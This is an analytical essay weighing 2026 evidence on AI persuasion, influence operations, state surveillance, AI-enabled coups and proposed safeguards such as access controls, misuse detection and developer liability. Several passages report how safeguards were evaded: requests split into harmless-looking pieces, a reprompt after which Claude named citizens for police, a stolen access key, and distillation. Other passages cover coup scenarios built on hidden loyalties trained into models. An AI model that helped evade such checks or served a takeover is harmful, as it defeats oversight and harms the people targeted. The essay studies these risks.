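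This is good evidence that short experiments overstate what a chatbot does in everyday use. It is weaker evidence about AI companions, because the covert chatbot waited for the subject to come up, while a manipulative companion could raise it every day. The participants also had no reason to feel close to the chatbot, and the persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were strangers too. The danger that an AI could exploit a person's affection for it remains largely untested.

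Political campaigns have tried to start such conversations themselves. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a growing number of campaigns used AI to text voters before the US midterm elections of November 2026, with systems that could hold thousands of conversations a day. In one campaign cited by Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded. If each of them had moved by 13 points, as in the experiments, the average shift across all the targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points.

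The need to reach people also limits how much money AI saves. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of contacting people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. Republicans accounted for about 90% of midterm spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about persuasive chatbots, since an advertisement is not a conversation and many other things affect an election, but it makes a very large effect from the advertisements unlikely.

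The companies that run popular chatbots have less trouble reaching people, because users come to them. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans seek election information from chatbots, which have given wrong facts about voting and recommended candidates. With that many users, even a small bias could matter. A covert bias that moves every user by 1 point changes average opinion by 1 point, while an open conversation that moves people by 21 points but reaches only 1.7% of them changes it by less than 0.4 points.

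Outsiders can also influence chatbots' answers. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of the liberal-leaning group Run for Something says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines's team built a system for this purpose, so the claim may be optimistic. But it suggests AI-provided information may be less centrally controlled than the paper warned, and also easier to corrupt.

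### Influence campaigns

Covert campaigns show what happens when propagandists use AI on people who have not volunteered for a study. Anthropic describes nine such campaigns and rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on one platform) to six. Most of the content attracted little or no genuine engagement.

One operation closely resembled the flood of falsehoods described in the paper. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, supported by more than 250 fake commenting accounts, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which could drive their beliefs apart. Anthropic found little sign of real readers and rated the operation Category Two. It gave the same rating to a platform aimed mainly at Malaysian voters, which a technology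 company in Istanbul sold access to. The platform had about a thousand fake accounts and data on all 222 of the country's parliamentary constituencies. It was presented as a defense against disinformation, much like the dishonest fact-checkers in the paper.

The operations that reached real audiences mostly used established media. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare material for a daily radio broadcast and reached Category Four. In another case, operators copied a real activist's account and used the copy to talk to the activist's contacts in Iran. This exploited trust in a person, while the paper discusses trust in an AI companion.

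In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a more successful campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes one Russian and one Iranian operation that used ChatGPT. The Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names.

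The Russian result weakens Tadepalli's claim that foreign influence operations are ineffective. That claim relies on OpenAI's first report, in which no operation scored above Category Two. But AI probably contributed little to the Russian result. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, a use also described by Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, and people writing such reports have an incentive to exaggerate their success. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), but much of the center's published material seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians.

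### Shared beliefs and corrections

A persuasive AI system could reach a huge audience without destroying consensus reality. If two groups rate their agreement with a statement at 40 and 60 out of 100, a chatbot that moves everyone up by 10 points leaves the gap at 20. Two chatbots that each push a different group 10 points further in its own direction would double the gap to 40.

Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against each person's existing view, which would tend to bring people together if it worked. They did not test a chatbot that constantly agrees with its users, which might do more to divide them. These experiments measure individual opinions and the disclosures measure audiences, so neither can establish whether AI has reduced a population's agreement on facts or its trust in the news. To find out, researchers would need to track both over time and separate the effect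 of AI from other influences, such as politics and social media. For now, there is no proof either way on whether AI is eroding consensus reality.

AI can also correct false beliefs. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,193 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and an AI model argued against it. The experiments removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. The conversations still worked when participants knew that the AI was meant to change their minds, and a single tailored message worked too. The effect shrank substantially only when the model had to argue without facts or evidence. At least for this kind of persuasion, good arguments seem to matter more than believing that the AI is neutral.

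The same ability can spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models argue for or against a theory that participants were unsure about. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, the models could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing for the truth gave them no consistent advantage. Participants whom the AI had misled reported more trust in AI than those it had corrected. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns of almost the opposite, that people will stop trusting anything, although widespread misplaced trust could be just as damaging.

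Some results were more encouraging. Later corrections reversed the harm. Participants who had heard the case against a conspiracy theory wrote much more accurate practice social media posts, while the misleading conversations had little effect on what people wrote. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them far less able to promote conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to do so. These protections depend on whoever runs the model. A propagandist with an open-weight model can leave out the instruction, and a company or government that controls a popular chatbot can decide which falsehoods it corrects.

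## Concentration of power and the proposed safeguards

The last of the four scenarios concerns the abuse of AI by those in power. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a government frightened of terrorism reserves powerful AI for a trusted minority, that minority can use it to watch and control a whole population without millions of willing officials. The minority can also use propaganda and autonomous weapons to suppress dissent. Because the rulers need so little cooperation, people can no longer resist by withholding it, and the regime locks in its power.

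Rulers' need for cooperation limits their power because officials can refuse, resign or leak. Suppose an illegal order requires 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If AI reduces the number to ten people, the chance of secrecy rises to about 90%. The same arithmetic makes a reckless release likely when many groups hold a dangerous model, but in this case requiring more people protects the public. The protection is weaker than this calculation suggests, since rulers pick loyal officials and fear can silence all of them at once.

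Hendrycks and colleagues add that totalitarian regimes have often fallen at vulnerable moments, such as the death of a dictator, and that AI could provide continuity. But a regime can last a long time without being permanent. A regime with a 5% chance of collapse each year lasts 20 years on average, and one with a 1% chance lasts 100. Permanent lock-in would require the yearly chance to fall almost to zero and stay there through wars, economic crises and succession disputes.

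Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that a corporation with powerful AI could entrench itself by manipulating its customers and gaining so much political influence that citizens no longer matter politically. They also worry that AI could freeze society's current values in place. An AI system trained in the 1960s would have absorbed moral defects that many people at the time did not notice, and today's systems may be absorbing ours. This worry is reasonable for any single model, but developers replace their models often, so values would freeze only if something prevented retraining or if AI shaped opinion so thoroughly that nobody wanted a change.

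### Surveillance with fewer people

The clearest real example of AI replacing a workforce is a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. According to Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, one Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used the model as the project's main engineering workforce. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can recognize people by voice and write a dossier on any phone number, and the subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes the dossiers.

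In China, a unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts. Anthropic reports that a single office now does the work with an AI assistant and produces thousands of investigations a month. Another operator, who did not know Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria in the local dialect. In Iran, an organization that claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year had Claude analyze 155,216 tweets, which led to a list of 39 opposition accounts.

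These cases support the claim that AI can do work that once required many willing people, at least in engineering, translation and analysis, although people still have to make the arrests. The cases do not show governments expanding surveillance because they fear AI misuse, since nearly all the targets were communities these states have long pursued. There is also no evidence that AI has made any of these regimes harder to remove.

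In Mali, wide access to AI helped a state, since the consultant needed only a commercial subscription. This also complicates the supposed choice between wide access, which helps terrorists, and tight control, which helps governments. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems across political regimes, likewise finds that the features that enable authoritarianism, including centralized data and gaps in oversight, do not depend on the type of regime or on highly advanced AI. Restricting the most capable models would not address those problems.

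### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, which US defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated surveillance by AI. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to blacklist the company or to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated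 the company a supply-chain risk.

Two courts have reached opposite conclusions. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. By then, the government had stopped relying on its claim that the company had backdoor access to deployed models. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's argument that overly restricted models could cause military operations to fail.

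On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

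This case shows that a government can punish a supplier for insisting on limits. It does not show that the Pentagon carried out or planned mass surveillance. If AI replaces officials who might have refused an order, the supplier becomes one of the few parties left that could refuse. In this case, its refusal was a weak safeguard because the limits existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Hegseth also said other vendors had never raised such concerns.

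There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Hegseth objected to giving a vendor "veto power" over the military, and voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A few people do control the leading laboratories. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, while a single share, which its seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the two co-founders held a majority of votes in 2025. After OpenAI restructured that year, a nonprofit foundation had the power to appoint the board of its business. But controlling a company does not give these people control of the country. Anthropic had to go to court to challenge its blacklisting, and corporate domination of politics through AI is still conjecture.

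### Coups and what might stop them

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes more specifically how AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to one person. An insider at an AI company could secretly train such loyalty into systems that an army later deploys. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan and carry out a takeover. The proposed remedies include rules against AI helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions, rather than one, access to powerful systems.

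The forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* applies the idea to hacking. It predicts that abilities like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos will spread to competitors and eventually to open models, so that a smaller coalition could disrupt important infrastructure at a decisive moment. That seems plausible, but disrupting a government is easier than replacing it, and the plotters would still need people or machines to obey them afterward.

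One reader of *AI-enabled coups* raised the possibility that leaders might use the safeguards themselves to put allies in charge of AI laboratories. Audits by several independent bodies would reduce that risk. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) objects more broadly that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because a regime cannot frighten an AI agent into obedience or win its loyalty, and automation could leave the regime with many redundant and disaffected citizens. This argument depends on AI remaining hard to control, since dictators will also benefit if developers learn to make it reliably obedient.

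*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration of power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that one must also explain why attempts to correct it would fail. Davidson and colleagues explain why soldiers might not refuse. It is harder to see why courts, rival companies and foreign governments would all fail to stop a takeover, especially since almost everyone, including most of the elite, would lose from one. The best available answer is that AI might change the balance of power faster than legislatures and courts can act.

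80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* includes a counterargument among its main objections to working on the problem: concentration could reduce other risks from AI. If fewer groups hold a dangerous model, there are fewer chances of a reckless release. The proposals to restrict access rely on the same reasoning.

### Restricted access

Hendrycks and colleagues want structured access for dangerous capabilities, with identity checks on customers. They also suggest using export controls and hardware features to limit who can obtain computing power. They say developers should have to show that the risk of catastrophic harm is minimal before publishing a model's weights.

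Anthropic's 2026 releases put some of these safeguards into practice. In April, through a program called Project Glasswing, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could use its hacking ability to secure their own software. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026. That is encouraging, but Fable had been available for less than three months, and the count would not include activity that evaded detection. One Mythos- or Fable-class model was involved in a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a system's output. Distillation can pass on abilities without the original's safeguards.

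Identity checks also have gaps. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters ran attacks for about three weeks using an access key stolen from one of their victims. A government agency that wants to spy on citizens is also the kind of established customer that passes screening.

In December 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the leading closed ones. Withholding a model therefore delays wider access to its capabilities by months, unless open-weight developers hold back too. How much the delay helps depends on the danger. Software companies can use it to repair flaws before attackers find them, which was the purpose of Glasswing. Producing vaccines and protective equipment against an unknown virus would probably take longer.

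Supporters of open release argue that it lets outsiders study models and lets a hospital use one without sending patients' data to a company. They also argue that it prevents suppliers and governments from cutting users off, a concern strengthened by the Pentagon dispute, in which federal agencies lost access to Claude although most had no part in the quarrel. Hendrycks and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, but add that this should not excuse withholding harmless information, such as details of training data. The two positions are compatible for most models but conflict over the most capable ones, because a developer would have to foresee what strangers might do after modifying a model that it can never recall. The 2023 paper also does not say who would judge the proof, and a regulator with that power could protect established companies from competition.

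Two years later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described the hardware controls in much more detail. They want states to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with licenses that record each chip, its recipient and any transfer. A chip could also prove its location by replying to signals from known landmarks. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometers away. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. Chips might also need regular authorization to keep working. They accept that such features would only reduce smuggling. The controls would also be less effective against someone running a downloaded model, which takes far fewer chips than training one, and whoever issued the authorizations would gain a great deal of power.

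*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of models equivalent to expert virologists. It is hard to determine which models this would cover. An OpenAI model had outscored most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions by early 2025, and open-weight models may have reached a similar score since, but no test score shows that a model can do everything a virologist does.

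The strategy's main addition is deterrence between states. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through espionage and cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by striking data centers. This suggests why a bid for world domination might fail, although it carries some risk of war. Deterrence would not help people whose own government spies on them with ordinary AI, because a surveillance platform like Mali's does not threaten other countries.

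### Detecting misuse

Hendrycks and colleagues expect some misuse to get past access controls, so they recommend research on anomaly detection, the automatic detection of unusual behavior. It has to be "adversarially robust", or reliable even when people try to evade it. Anthropic's cases show why this is difficult. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying tools, but the safeguards were less effective when the developer split the work into harmless-looking pieces. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to prepare a report on suppressing unrest but, after another prompt, named ten private citizens for the police to "control".

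Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable ones, not typical ones, and such company reports do not show what share of misuse the companies catch. Fifty detected operations could be 50 out of 60 or 50 out of 5,000. Comparing two independent searches is one way to estimate the total. If one search finds 40 operations, another finds 30, and 10 appear in both, the second search found a quarter of the first one's 40. If it also found a quarter of all operations, there are 120 in total, and the two searches together missed 60. The real number would probably be higher, because the best-hidden operations tend to escape both searches. Companies already exchange some of the information needed for this comparison. For example, Anthropic found a political influence operation in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI.

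Better detection can also intrude more on privacy. Suppose ten of a million users are planning serious harm, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It flags nine dangerous users and about 1,000 innocent ones, whose private conversations someone may then read. A more accurate detector would flag fewer innocent users, but false alarms tend to be common when threats are rare.

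Detection also misses some of the most powerful users. Mali's platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped further development work but not the surveillance. In Claude Gov, the version for US national security agencies, a monitor scores prompts for risk, but according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic therefore cannot detect top-down misuse by its own government, though there are good reasons to keep classified work from a private company.

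### Making developers pay for harm

The 2023 paper's last suggestion is to make developers legally liable for the harm their models cause. A developer that does not pay for this harm has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It prevents $20 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking, but a company that bears none of the harm would save money by skipping it. Under strict liability, the precaution would cut the company's expected payments from $40 million to $20 million, leaving it $10 million better off after paying for the precaution.

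A negligence rule could have the same effect as strict liability if courts knew which precautions were reasonable. That is hard to know when good practice changes every year. Strict liability leaves the judgment to the company, which knows the most about its own model. Insurers could also charge careless developers more. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to pay, at a minimum, for harms that more careful development or testing could have prevented, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

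The incentive is weakest for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If the company in the example had only $500 million, the precaution would save it just $5 million in expected payments, which is less than the precaution costs, so the company would skip it. A pandemic that killed millions would bankrupt any developer, so liability for catastrophes needs compulsory insurance or safety rules that apply beforehand. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that developers be presumed partly responsible when someone uses their AI to cause great harm. If "partly" meant 30%, the precaution would save only $6 million, again less than it costs, even for a company that could pay its full share.

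The strict liability that "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" proposes could add to the concentration of power the paper warns about, because large companies could afford insurance more easily than small ones. Developers might also withhold useful products if they had to pay for every harm but earned only part of the benefit to society. Victims might struggle to prove which model an attacker used, especially if it was a modified open-weight model.

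### Enacted duties and voluntary promises

California's bill SB 1047 would have been an early test of developer liability. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. A year later, he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require them to compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

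The European Union's AI Act goes further on prevention by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025, to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. On compensation, the European Commission abandoned a proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but a revised directive on defective products covers software, including AI. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. Victims will not have to prove negligence, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover some of the developers whose releases worry Hendrycks and colleagues most.

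US federal commitments are mostly voluntary. The White House said on December 3, 2026, that six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The promises come from an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. These promises could improve safety, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise does not face the fines that SB 53 allows.

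Courts may impose some liability without new AI laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with the states. The suits concern safety claims and harm to individuals, so a victory for the states would not settle whether a developer is liable when a third party uses its model for mass violence.
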